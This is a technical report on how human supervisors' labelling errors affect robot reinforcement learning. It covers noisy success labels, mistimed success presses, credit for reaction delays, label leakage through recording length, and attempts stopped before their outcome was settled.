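Informative marks added only 5.3 points to the policy's success rate on the first benchmark, where it succeeded 81.7% of the time even with shuffled marks, and 5.6 points on the second. The drop of about three points from flipping 10% of the marks was therefore 60% of that benefit on the first benchmark and half of it on the second. Flipping 20% removed about 80% and 73%. The policy was robust mainly because it didn't depend much on the marks. It also learned from demonstrations, which the group left uncorrupted and sampled three times as often as the practice data. A robot with a sparse reward and few demonstrations would have fewer other signals to learn from.

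The random flips may also account for less of the drop than it appears from the table, because many other departures from the chosen settings lowered performance by a similar amount. Marking the top 40% as positive instead of the top 30% lowered it by 2.5 and 2.2 points, not much less than the random flips did, although this changes 10% of the marks, all of them near the dividing line, where a change should matter least. Using five critics instead of two lowered performance by 2.3 and 1.9 points, although it made the critics' predictions slightly more accurate.

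A human success label would also enter this system at an earlier stage. The critic learns from the outcome of whole episodes, so changing a failure to a success moves its training target by half of the full scale at every state in the episode. One false success could therefore distort many marks together, an effect that the experiment with independent flips doesn't reproduce. Zhao and colleagues warn that systematic errors on rare recovery states are a separate risk.

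For comparison, real raters in the older Atari study made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. The researchers measured the effect of such mistakes by training on simulated labels with different error rates. At the human rate, the effect was minor in most of the nine games but severe in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain no reward and only a few labels are informative. The game is among the closest of the nine to a robot task with a sparse reward, so its result is probably a better guide here than the average across all nine.

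To allow for mistakes, the learning method also assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, which kept the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%. This stops a reward model from assigning extreme rewards to explain a single odd label. The assumption suits random mistakes but wouldn't correct the raters' shared preference for hitting the ball.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares random errors with errors that depend on the situation. A simulated teacher compared pairs of movements by simulated walking robots, and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of its answers. In some runs they flipped answers at random, and in others they flipped answers about pairs with similar movements, pairs with very different motor forces, or pairs that the reward model couldn't separate. Each score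 is an average of five runs, and higher is better.

| Which answers were wrong | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 30% wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 473 | 848 | 363 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 381 | 777 | 517 |
| Pairs with different motor forces | 642 | 440 | 905 | 625 |
| Pairs the reward model was unsure about | 550 | 182 | 918 | 498 |
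| Similar movements and unsure model | 562 | 295 | 762 | 369 |

For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, every kind of targeted error did more harm than random error at both of these rates. At 30%, the most harmful errors were on pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, where correct answers would have been most informative. Across the three robots in the study, targeted errors did more harm than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons at the 10% rate. For the walker, however, several kinds of targeted error did less harm than random error. Scores also varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

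Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar movements can be mild because such movements usually deserve similar rewards, so choosing the wrong one teaches little that is false. This doesn't hold for the plug, because images that look alike can show different outcomes. An image of a plug on the rim may closely resemble an image of a seated plug, but it deserves a reward of 0 instead of 1.

The group also replaced the simulated teacher with a vision-language model. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model chose wrongly in 45.8% of the comparisons, but its policy finished with a score of −201, compared with −2,237 with random errors at the same rate. Most of the wrong answers came when the images were similar. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, yet its policy scored −158, compared with −22 with random errors at that rate. The error rate alone was a poor guide to what the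 policy learned, although the larger models had just one run each, which is too few to establish a pattern.

### Keeping human labels out of the reward

Another way to limit the damage is to use human judgement for something other than the reward. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called HuGE that does this. A person sees two states that the robot has reached and says which is closer to the goal. A model trained on these answers picks promising states for the robot to return to, and the robot explores at random from there.

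The policy learns from the recorded movements without using the person's answers. If the robot tried to reach one place and ended up in another, the recording is still a correct example of how to reach the second place, so the algorithm relabels it with that place as the goal (hindsight relabelling). Wrong human answers can send the robot to explore an unhelpful area, but they don't teach it that it has reached a goal when it hasn't.

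In a simulated maze of four rooms, the group added increasing amounts of noise to the distances a simulated person used for comparisons. The robot took longer to learn but ended up equally accurate. With heavy noise, the learned map of promising places had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. A policy trained to climb that map could have ended up at a wrong peak. HuGE sent the robot towards all three, which wasted time on two of them, but it still learned the route to the goal. This noise was partly situational too, because it caused more errors when two places were almost equally far from the goal than when their distances from it were very different.

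The slower learning would take up a lot of time on a real robot arm. HuGE needed about 20 hours of robot time and 130 human labels to learn a pick-and-place task, even after five demonstrations. Torne and colleagues tested noisier labels in simulation, so they don't report how much longer the real arm would have taken with them.

The separation also relies on the robot's record of where it ended up. In simulation the states were exact positions, but on the real robot they were camera images. If a crooked plug and a seated plug produce the same image, hindsight relabelling will treat them as the same goal. HuGE can tolerate a person's mistakes about which way to explore, but it can't recover information the sensors didn't capture.

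### Combining several people's labels

If three people judge the same episode independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the probability that at least two are wrong, making the majority wrong, is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. In the earlier example, a majority vote of three such supervisors would reduce the false-failure rate from 10% to 2.8% and the false-success rate from 5% to 0.7%. At a true success rate of 10%, the share of labelled successes that are false would fall from a third to about 6%.

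Taking the majority of three labels requires three times as many judgements, so the 500 labels in the Jenga run would become 1,500. Asking for a second opinion only where the first is least trustworthy would require fewer, and the base rates make it easy to predict where that is. Early in training, the least trustworthy labels are the successes. At a true success rate of 10%, there are 13.5 labelled successes per 100 episodes, and a second person with the same independent error rates would reject nearly all of the false ones. If a success counted only when both people agreed, the false share of labelled successes would fall to 2.7%, slightly better than with a majority of three, and this would take 13.5 extra judgements instead of 200. However, the second person would also reject some real successes, raising the combined false-failure rate from 10% to 19%. Near the end of training, it makes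 more sense to check the labelled failures, about half of which would be real successes.

All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful when everyone watches the same recording. Suppose each rater still has a 5% false-success rate, but in 4% of failures the socket is hidden and every rater wrongly marks a success, while the remaining errors are independent. A majority of three then has a false-success rate of 4.0%, hardly better than one rater. A rater who can see the socket from the other side might catch the failures that ten more raters watching the same recording would miss.

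Diversity among raters can help if it makes their mistakes less alike. Torne and colleagues trained a robot in a simulated kitchen on 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries, who weren't selected for expertise. The robot did better than when it was trained on 1,670 comparisons from four people or on simulated labels. This suggests that a mixed crowd needn't damage learning. But the crowd gave 60% more labels than the group of four, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of quantity. The training method, HuGE, was also built to tolerate bad labels, and the same crowd might have done more harm if its answers had served as the reward.

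A training system can also try to remove wrong labels without asking more people. RIME, the method that Li and colleagues used in most of their tests, compares each human answer with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the answers that agree with the prediction and can reverse those that strongly disagree. This works best when mistakes are scattered, because the reward model can learn from the correct labels on similar attempts, and its prediction will then differ from the wrong label. If the supervisor marks every plug left on the rim as a success, the reward model learns the same mistake, so the filter keeps the wrong labels and may even flag a rare correct one as an error.

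Li and colleagues compared RIME with three algorithms that have no filter, using simulated errors of several kinds and amounts. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons for HalfCheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for a four-legged robot. They conclude that filtering often doesn't help. However, four equally good algorithms would each miss first place 75% of the time. RIME came first more often than that on the walker and the four-legged robot, and did clearly worse than the other algorithms only on HalfCheetah.

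Filtering also discards experience. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the positively marked practice data, success fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark and 4.5 on the other, a larger drop than with 10% of the marks flipped. The comparison is loose because their filter removed behaviour that the critic rated as poor, not labels that looked wrong. Still, it suggests that a laboratory should check what else it would lose before deleting doubtful episodes.

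High agreement between raters is a similarly limited sign of quality. If three people label every episode and each independently errs 10% of the time, they agree on 73% of episodes, and only about 0.14% of their unanimous labels are wrong. A laboratory that kept only the unanimous episodes would have very clean data, provided that the errors were independent. But if the socket is sometimes hidden, the raters will disagree about some of those episodes and be unanimously wrong about others. The filter then removes many of the attempts from which the robot could have learned the difficult last millimetre, and keeps the false successes that fooled all three raters. It would also fail to remove the effect of the Atari raters' preference for hitting the ball, because raters who share a preference agree with one another.

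## Success called too early or too late

A supervisor can correctly judge that an attempt succeeds but press the success button too early or too late. The label for the whole episode is then correct, but the reward goes to the wrong step. Laboratories still rely on people pressing the button during the attempt. For example, in the real-robot experiments of *SLOPE* (2026), which follow HIL-SERL's training procedure, a person confirms success while the policy is running.

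### Pressing before the plug is in

Suppose a plug is lined up with its socket and needs ten more steps to be fully inserted. The supervisor sees that it is about to work, presses "success" and ends the episode, which sets the critic's target for that step to 1. If the supervisor had waited until the plug was fully in, the target would have been at most 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, with a discount factor of 0.99. The critic therefore learns to value stopping at the unfinished position more than finishing. With the steeper discount that HIL-SERL used for the memory card (γ = 0.97), the target for waiting would be at most about 0.74.

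The inflated value can change how the robot reaches that point, even though the robot can't press the button itself and so can't choose to stop there. Suppose a hasty approach brings the plug to the mouth of the socket in 30 steps, slightly crooked, and the final ten-step push then works half the time. A careful approach takes 35 steps, and the same ten-step push then always works. With correctly timed labels, the hasty approach earns an average discounted reward of 0.33 and the careful one 0.64. If the supervisor presses as soon as the plug reaches the mouth, the hasty approach earns 0.74 and the careful one 0.70. The robot then learns to be hasty, because the attempt ends before the final push, which is the only part where the extra care helps.

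Calling success early also deprives the robot of practice. If the supervisor always presses the success key a second early, the robot never records the last second of an insertion. At test time nobody ends the attempt at that point, and the policy has to make a push it has never practised. Demonstrations could supply the missing push, but in Hugging Face's version of HIL-SERL the success key ends those too, so a supervisor with this habit would cut it from both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

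Supervisors sometimes call success early on purpose. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) describes trials in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model controlled a real robot that had to press a lift button. Under the written instructions, the robot had to push the button in, and touching it was not enough. The button was stiff, so the human operator counted the gripper's contact with the button as success, and the paper reports its results on that basis. This was a test, so the decision didn't affect any training. In a training run, the same decision would reward the robot at first touch and give it no incentive to push harder.

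### Pressing after the plug is in

If the supervisor presses one second late, the reward arrives ten steps after the plug seats. The seating step is then worth 0.90 instead of 1, and the value of every earlier step shrinks by the same factor. This does little harm if the supervisor is equally late every time, because all successes lose the same share of their value, failures still earn nothing, and the ranking of behaviours doesn't change.

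Some reward schemes also penalise time. The robots in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) receive 10 for a success and lose 0.05 at all other steps. At ten steps a second, a press one second late would reduce their reward by 0.5, or 5% of the reward for success, in addition to the loss from discounting. *Robometer* (2026) uses a base reward of −1 at every step until success, so ten late steps could lower the total by ten points. However, it adds a learned reward between 0 and 1 to each step, which would cancel most of that loss if the model recognised the finished scene. An automatic labeller, not a person, marks success in *Robometer*.

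Delays that vary with the situation are more worrying. A supervisor might press 0.3 seconds after an insertion that is easy to see, but wait two seconds to be sure when the gripper hides the socket. The visible insertion then keeps 97% of its value and the hidden one 82%. At γ = 0.97 the figures are 91% and 54%. Both insertions are equally good, but the reward favors the one that the supervisor can confirm quickly.

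The robot also keeps acting until the supervisor signals success. If it holds still with the plug in, the critic learns that holding still leads to a reward, and the policy learns to wait. This is harmless if the job ends there, and may even help if the plug tends to slip out. But if the robot is supposed to let go and fetch the next plug, it has learned to wait for a signal that won't come once training is over. In a task where success lasts only a moment, such as pressing a button, the late reward may instead reinforce the movement away from the button. These effects follow from the update rule, but their size on a real robot would depend on how often the supervisor was late and how much the delay varied.

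### How long people take to react

Early systems for live human feedback had to account for reaction time because they asked people to judge individual actions. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed *TAMER*, in which a person watches a machine act and gives it positive or negative feedback. The system learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action it expects to be rated highest.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used a trainer's button presses to teach a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next, so the system divided the credit for each press among the recent actions. The designers chose a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and each action's share of the credit was the probability that the trainer had meant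 that action. The distribution gave no credit to the last 0.2 seconds, because a person could not have responded to them yet. For the car, it spread the credit evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press. With a robot that acts ten times a second, this would give four actions a quarter of the credit each.

Nineteen people trained cars this way, and over the first five episodes their cars did better on average than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned from the task's own reward. The comparison tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much spreading the credit contributed.

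A physical robot adds its own delay. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) taught a wheeled robot called Nexi to approach an object, turn away from it or keep its distance. They assumed a human delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. But Nexi also took a moment to start moving visibly after it chose a new action, so feedback on the previous action could be credited to one the trainer hadn't seen yet. They made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see it and respond. Knox, the only trainer, knew the system well, so these sessions don't show how a newcomer would do.

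People may also wait on purpose. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues had nine people each spend 15 minutes training software to play an Atari bowling game. The trainers tended to watch the pins fall before giving feedback, so it came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The group compared two ways of allowing for this delay. One spread the credit evenly over the period from 0.28 to 4 seconds before the feedback, which put just over half of it between two and four seconds. The other used a curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, with most of its weight in the first second and only about 1% beyond two seconds. The even spread produced better players. Eight other people had trained with the curve, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap, but giving the decisive action so little credit is an obvious disadvantage. *Prosody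 as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used a similar curve.

The bowling trainers are probably a better guide to the timing of success presses than the 0.2-second minimum, because a supervisor who wants to be sure that a plug is in will also watch for the outcome. Measurements of this delay on real robots are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns other decisions. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant let a robot stay stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds before intervening, because it sometimes freed itself. A novice admitted that they could have stepped in sooner. *CARE* (2026) used preset delays of up to two seconds to test how well a robot copes with slow human responses, so it did not measure how slow people are.

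A supervisor who watches by video also sees events late. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) traces the delays in remote control through the network, the control software, the robot's joints and the video link. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay made operators slower at a task with a 2 cm target, partly because they overshot and had to correct. When a supervisor marks a success, the video delay adds to the time they need to decide and react.

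TAMER's way of dividing credit doesn't transfer directly to a success button. TAMER treats each press as a complete judgement of recent actions and ignores what happens later, whereas a sparse reward marks a single event. Splitting that reward among four steps wouldn't show which of them ended the task. It would be simpler to move the whole label back by the supervisor's usual delay and drop the steps after it. If the delay were always between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, moving the label back by 0.4 seconds would leave an error of at most two steps, or about 2% of the value. But if the supervisor anticipated success and pressed early, moving the label back would increase the error.

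### Marking the moment on a recording

Reaction time matters less if people mark the moment of success on a recording, which they can replay. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) used this approach at Google DeepMind in *RoboCat*, which describes a model that controls several kinds of robot arm. The model learns a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, then practises alone to produce more training data. It needs success detectors to identify successful practice episodes and determine when the scene needs a reset.

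To train the detectors, the group asked people to mark the points where a task changed from unsolved to solved, or back. Software then copied each label to every later frame until the next mark. An episode of 1,200 steps typically needed fewer than five marks, and often just one, because a solved task usually stays solved from one frame to the next.

One mistimed mark can mislabel many frames. The real robots ran at 10 or 20 steps a second, so a mark one second off gives 10 to 20 frames the wrong label. In a two-minute episode at 10 steps a second, that is less than 1% of all frames, but it is half of those within a second of the true moment, and these frames show where success begins.

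Early marks probably do more harm than late ones. Suppose the plug goes in halfway through the two-minute episode and stays there. A mark that is one second late labels ten frames of a seated plug "unsolved", but 590 similar frames are labelled correctly and outweigh them. A mark that is one second early labels ten frames "solved" while the plug is still going in. The robot may pass through that position only once per episode, so if the annotator is always early, the training data may contain few correctly labelled examples of it.

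Forgetting a mark is much worse than misplacing it. If a plug goes in after 40 seconds and falls out after 60, an annotator who doesn't mark the fall wrongly labels the last 600 frames as successes.

RoboCat's success detectors were about 90% accurate, even though they used three cameras to reduce the chance of a hidden view. If that figure refers to single frames, the detectors mislabelled about 120 frames in a 1,200-step episode, far more than if they had only marked success one second early or late. Bousmalis and colleagues counted successes by eye for the final results instead of relying on the detectors. Each task had about 100 test episodes, and detector errors in 10% of them could have shifted the success rate by up to ten percentage points. The group also counted by eye in the block-stacking tasks, where the available hand-written rule missed clear successes because it required the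 arm to finish at a particular height.

The end of a recording also mattered because RoboCat receives its goal as an image, which during training was often the last image of the same episode. If the recording continued after the task was finished, that image might show the robot wherever it had drifted. The group trimmed final steps that did not differ significantly from the last image on a measure of image similarity. This removes much of the idle time left by a late stop. However, if the gripper hides a plug, the last millimetre of the push might change the image so little that the same rule would trim it too.

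### How the length of a recording gives away the label

Someone also has to decide when each recording stops. If successes and failures stop under different rules, a model can learn to tell them apart without using evidence of how the task went. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) point out this problem in their own data in *Rollout then Recycle*. They released 3,118 attempts by seven robot policies at 12 tabletop tasks, along with 600 human demonstrations. A human operator labelled each attempt as successful, suboptimal (the robot achieved the goal, but with a poor finish) or failed. There was no time limit. Recordings of successful and suboptimal attempts were cut at completion, but recordings of failures continued until the operator stopped them.

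A failed recording may end with the arm standing idle, while a successful one ends as the task is completed. Suppose successes last about 10 seconds and failures about 30. A model that labels everything under 20 seconds a success would score almost perfectly on such recordings, but on a live robot it would label every attempt a success in the first few seconds, regardless of what had happened. A model that had learned to associate stillness with failure would reject a robot that had inserted a plug and stopped. Testing on held-out recordings from the same collection wouldn't reveal either fault, because those recordings end under the same rules.

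One operator supervised all three robot stations, so a failure's length may also partly reflect how soon the operator stopped it. The "done" flag on these failures marks the operator's decision to stop, not a final state of the task, which matters for the critic.

A separate problem in the same data is that successful attempts end with a reward of 1, but the 106 suboptimal ones get 0, even though the robot achieved the goal. An algorithm that uses only the reward therefore treats about one in eight of the policies' completed attempts as failures. In the tea-towel task, the figure is 39 out of 108. A laboratory that cares about neat folding may want this, but one that only wants the towel folded would have to change the rewards first.

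Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over or the player dies, and the learner can tell from such an ending that something has gone wrong, even if it never sees the task's reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed this hint in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) because they wanted to know what software could learn from human comparisons alone, and the hint would have made their method look better than it was. In the robot simulations, they replaced the early endings with a penalty that the system had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game from the software, so that play seemed to continue without a break.

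Their reward model would also have had difficulty with episodes of different lengths. The model predicted which of two clips a person would prefer by adding up a reward over the steps of each. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and changes none of the predicted choices, so the comparisons can't determine this constant. It would matter a great deal in whole episodes, because the same 0.1 adds 2 points to an episode of 20 steps and 20 points to one of 200. A positive constant would encourage the robot to keep an episode going, and a negative one would encourage it to end the episode quickly. The group shifted the rewards to an average of zero, but they did this by convention, and the model hadn't learned it from people's choices.

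### Better-timed labels

Selvaraj and colleagues advise anyone who trains a model on their recordings to clip them or match their lengths. Equal length isn't enough if every failure clip comes from the idle end of a recording. A laboratory could take clips from throughout the failed attempts and keep recording for a few seconds after each success, so that both successes and failures include some stillness. Other clues might remain. For example, in their cable-clipping task, all 270 attempts by the policies failed and the only successes are the 50 human demonstrations, so a model could separate successes from failures by recognising how a person drives the arm.

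Requiring the finished state to last for a moment helps against presses made in passing. *EvoHIL* (2026) does this with a success detector, updated during training from human confirmations, that gives a reward only when its score stays above a high threshold for several frames in a row. At ten frames a second, a five-frame requirement delays the reward by 0.4 seconds and lowers its value by about 4%, equally for every success. It filters out a single misleading frame, but a plug resting on the rim can stay still for five frames as easily as a seated one. An early press also still gets through, because the requirement applies only to the detector and a person's confirmation triggers the reward directly. *EvoHIL* does allow for late or missing confirmations, since it doesn't assume that every frame without one is a failure.

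Marking from video removes most of the reaction delay and may take little time. For each task in *Event2Reward* (2026), a person took about a minute to mark the important events in five recordings of real robot arms. The marks helped to build a reward model. In one extra run per method, the robot reached its target in 15 minutes with that model and in about 45 with a sparse reward. The model also rewards partial progress, so the faster result isn't evidence that better timing helps. At 12 seconds a recording, marking all 500 episodes of HIL-SERL's Jenga run would take 100 minutes, longer than the run itself, although such short episodes would probably need less time each. A laboratory could save effort by marking only the episodes labelled as successes, because the press carries a reward only in those. The annotator could also leave doubtful frames unmarked rather than call them "solved"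 or "unsolved", as Zhai and colleagues did with the stretch just before the end of each recording.

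## Attempts abandoned before the outcome was settled

A supervisor may end a robot's attempt to insert a plug into a socket because the plug is scraping along the rim. The robot might have failed anyway, but it might also have backed off, realigned the plug and pushed it in. If it would have succeeded, the training data lose a success and an example of how to recover. They also lose experience of the states that follow a mistake, which the robot will probably encounter again after training.

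### What 40 stops do to 100 attempts

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to insert a plug and succeeds cleanly in 50. Something goes wrong in the other 50, but the robot would recover in 30 of these if it could carry on, so its true success rate is 80%. The supervisor stops 40 of the 50 troubled attempts and can't tell which ones would succeed. On average, 24 of the stopped attempts would have succeeded, and of the ten left to run, six succeed and four fail.

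To compare robot time, suppose a clean success takes 10 seconds, a recovery takes 20, and a failure runs to a 30-second limit. The supervisor stops the robot after 7 seconds, and every reset takes 10 seconds.

| | No stops | 40 troubled attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 50 | 50 |
| Recoveries | 30 | 6 |
| Failures that ran to the limit | 20 | 4 |
| Stopped attempts | 0 | 40 |
| Recorded success rate | 80% | 56% |
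| Robot time, including resets | 2,700 s | 2,020 s |

The stops save 680 seconds, a quarter of the total, but the robot succeeds less often with them (about 100 times an hour, compared with 107), and recoveries fall from 40 an hour to about 11.

The remaining data are also biased, in a direction that depends on how the system treats the stopped attempts. If it counts them as failures, attempts with a mistake appear to succeed 12% of the time instead of 60%. If it discards them, the robot appears 93% reliable, because 56 of the remaining 60 attempts succeeded, and mistakes appear in only one in six recorded attempts instead of half.

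Counting the stops as failures can also make the robot prefer a worse method. Suppose a gentler approach never looks wrong but fails to seat the plug fully 30% of the time. The supervisor has no reason to interrupt it, so its recorded success rate is its true rate, 70%. The approach with the visible mistakes would succeed 80% of the time if left to finish, but its recorded rate is 56%, so the robot learns to prefer the gentler one.

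A supervisor who can recognise hopeless attempts does much better. If they stop 18 of the 20 attempts that would fail and only 6 of the 30 that would recover, the recorded success rate is 74% and the robot achieves about 121 successes an hour, more than it would without any stops.

A supervisor who can't tell which troubled attempts will recover should consider how often the robot recovers. With the timings above, stopping every troubled attempt gives more successes per hour only if fewer than about 49% would recover. Recoveries are rare at the start of training, but the threshold is also lower then, because a fresh attempt is unlikely to succeed. If only 5% of attempts succeed cleanly, the threshold falls to about 6.5%.

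### Would the robot have recovered?

A search found no study that counts how often real supervisors stop a robot that would have succeeded. The available evidence from real people is about takeovers. Deciding to take over is similar to deciding to stop an attempt, so these studies give some idea of what prompts supervisors to stop one.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot during training on three tasks. The robot was making less progress just before they took over than at other times. This was partly to be expected, because participants were meant to intervene when the robot was failing or progressing too slowly. But slow progress doesn't necessarily mean an attempt will fail. A robot working a plug loose from the rim may hardly move for several seconds before it succeeds.

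Some supervisors suspect that they stepped in too soon. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, an experienced participant who had intervened because a robot was navigating inefficiently said it looked as if the robot would have corrected itself if the participant had been more patient. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Mulligan*, in training real robot arms to insert a marker, thread a nut and route a cable. Their operators stepped in before a mistake became irreversible, so they interrupted some attempts that would have succeeded. The researchers therefore measured success in separate episodes without interventions, but they don't estimate how many interventions were unnecessary.

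In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two real robots on household tasks such as handling socks and using a microwave. Two annotators examined 37 failed episodes that nobody had interrupted and judged the state of the scene when the error began, settling disagreements by discussion. In 14 episodes, the task was still possible and the robot's hand had strayed only slightly from a successful movement. In 15, the task was still possible but the hand had strayed further, with the dividing line at 3 cm on average. In the other 8, the scene had changed so that success was impossible.

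Of the 37 failures, 29 (78%) were still recoverable when the error began. A supervisor who judged the task impossible at that point would usually have been wrong. But the robot failed in all 37 cases, so the audit can't show how often it recovers from such errors by itself. Chen and colleagues mention that when they restarted the original policy from failed states, it typically repeated the failure.

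The original policy tended to repeat its mistake, but it could often finish the task from a slightly different position. The group chose 30 failed states across three tasks and physically put the robot and the objects back into each one. The robot then made a 30-step corrective movement, chosen by a learned model, before the original policy took over again. It recovered 19 times with the model's top-ranked correction, 10 times with a middle-ranked one and once with the lowest-ranked.

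Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found a similar pattern in simulation, where a computer can restore a saved state exactly. They saved the state of each episode at regular intervals, then restarted it several times from these points with slight random variations in the robot's movements. They called a point recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the chance of success in the time left was at least 50%.

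In one set of 66 failed attempts by a pretrained robot model, only 14 had a saved point from which the model could recover by continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also try a fixed routine of pausing, letting go of anything it held, backing away and trying again. In the other 32, neither option was good enough at any saved point. This suggests that the robot was unlikely to succeed for much of the attempt, so stopping early would have lost little.

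Both studies start from attempts that ended in failure, so they leave out premature stops, which cut off attempts that looked bad but would have succeeded. To count premature stops, a researcher would have to record when a supervisor wanted to stop the robot, and then let it continue.

Recordings of what happens after a mistake can be useful even if the robot doesn't recover. Chen and colleagues replaced the robot's actions in failed attempts with better ones suggested by their model, then trained the policy on these corrections and the successful attempts. The policy's average success rate across five tasks was 85.3%, compared with 62.7% for a policy trained on the same recordings without the corrections. While the robot collected these recordings, people only reset the scene and labelled the outcomes. If a supervisor had ended each attempt at the first error, the model would have had no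 later frames to correct.

The method worked best on small errors, and its checks sometimes failed to detect hopeless situations. Of the 8 episodes in which success had become impossible, 3 still contributed corrections to the training data. Those 3 supplied about 7% of all corrections, so the harm was probably limited, but these failures mean that an automatic rule for stopping hopeless attempts would make mistakes too.

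### The case for stopping early

Safety is the strongest reason to stop a robot. A jammed plug can break a connector or strain the arm, and an example of a recovery is not worth that damage. Supervisors also want to avoid filling the training data with pointless movement or letting the robot explore situations that a competent one would never enter.

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, studied how much such stops can speed up learning. Their method chooses a set of states in which the robot may practise, based on where an expert policy goes. If the robot leaves this set, the episode ends and it gets no further reward. The robot therefore has fewer states to explore, but it might lose access to a useful one. The paper proves a limit on this loss:

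loss ≤ H × (sum of h(s) over all states that trigger a stop)

Here the loss is the gap in reward between the expert and the best policy the robot could learn with the stops in place. H is the number of steps in an episode, and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once during an episode. If the expert never visits the forbidden states, the loss is zero.

The limit includes the factor H because the proof allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. With a sparse reward, a stopped episode can lose at most 1 in total, so the same argument gives a tighter limit. The loss can't exceed the share of the expert's episodes that a stop would cut short. If we treat the robot in the 100-attempt example as the expert, the limit is 40 percentage points. Its recorded success rate falls by 24 points, while a robot that learned to avoid mistakes altogether would lose nothing.

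Ainsworth and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with automatic stops. In one task, a character slid unpredictably over an icy grid with holes in it. The researchers made half of the squares end the attempt, choosing those that the best possible policy was least likely to visit. Across 100 trials, two standard learning algorithms reached good performance much sooner with the stops than without them, and their final performance was only slightly worse. Turning too many squares into stops began to cut off the route to the goal.

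Ending episodes early also improved the final result for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot that Li and colleagues used in their tests of wrong labels. Without early stops, many policies flipped the robot over and scooted it along the ground, which earned some reward but didn't lead to proper running. The researchers ended an episode whenever the robot's position or speed left the range seen in a good policy. This ruled out the scooting, and over 48 training runs the robots learned faster and ran better.

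The conditions in these experiments favoured stopping. The states worth visiting were already known from a good policy, whereas a supervisor has to guess them. On the icy grid, a character in a hole had only a 1% chance of escaping at each step, so ending the episode there gave up very little. Stopping a robot that recovers from 60% of its mistakes would give up much more. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training with stops at first and then without them, which could let the robot learn recoveries later.

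Ending an attempt early doesn't always speed up learning, even when the attempt really is hopeless. Ankile and colleagues trained a simulated arm to put a square nut on a peg, using RLPD, the learning algorithm on which HIL-SERL is based. The robot never succeeded in about the first 80,000 steps. The group wondered whether the many failures in its data were slowing its learning, so they tried ending doomed episodes early. This made no clear difference to the speed of learning across five training runs.

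The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate, averaged over training, extended about 12 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The contrast with HalfCheetah may also be due to the task, since a failed insertion earns no reward and there was therefore no rewarded bad habit for the stops to prevent. No person decided when to end these episodes. In some of the group's other runs, a human operator did end failing attempts but also took over the controls, so those runs can't isolate the effect of stopping.

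Once a robot mostly succeeds, even a few needless stops can cost more time than the correct ones save. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it pays to stop a robot and start again:

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (time saved per failure ÷ cost of a needless reset)

The false-alarm rate here is the share of attempts stopped among those that would have succeeded. The time lost to a needless reset includes the new attempt. For the two pretrained robot models in the main tests, the break-even rate, above which stopping early wastes more time than it saves, was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even with a hypothetical detector that recognised every failure immediately. One of those models failed in just 66 of 481 attempts, so there was little time to save and many successes to interrupt.

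The group also tested an automatic monitor that, much as a supervisor might, raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. They tuned it for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Acting on its alarms raised the cost of each completed task by about 8% of the cost of a reset, compared with never intervening. The calculation covers robots already trained and at work, and ignores what a robot might learn from a recovery. It also allows more false alarms when failures are common, as they are early in training.

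An unnecessary intervention can waste time and can also make a robot fail a task it would have completed alone. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an automatic supervisor had taken over in all 11 tasks that a robot completed alone but failed under supervision.

### Checking whether the stops were right

A laboratory could measure its own premature stops by having the system ignore, say, one in five stop requests, chosen at random, unless the supervisor marks the situation as dangerous. In the 100-attempt example, 8 of the 40 stopped attempts would run to the end and about 5 would succeed, which would show that most of the stops were premature. Finishing those 8 attempts would take about 136 seconds of robot time, a fifth of the time the 40 stops saved.

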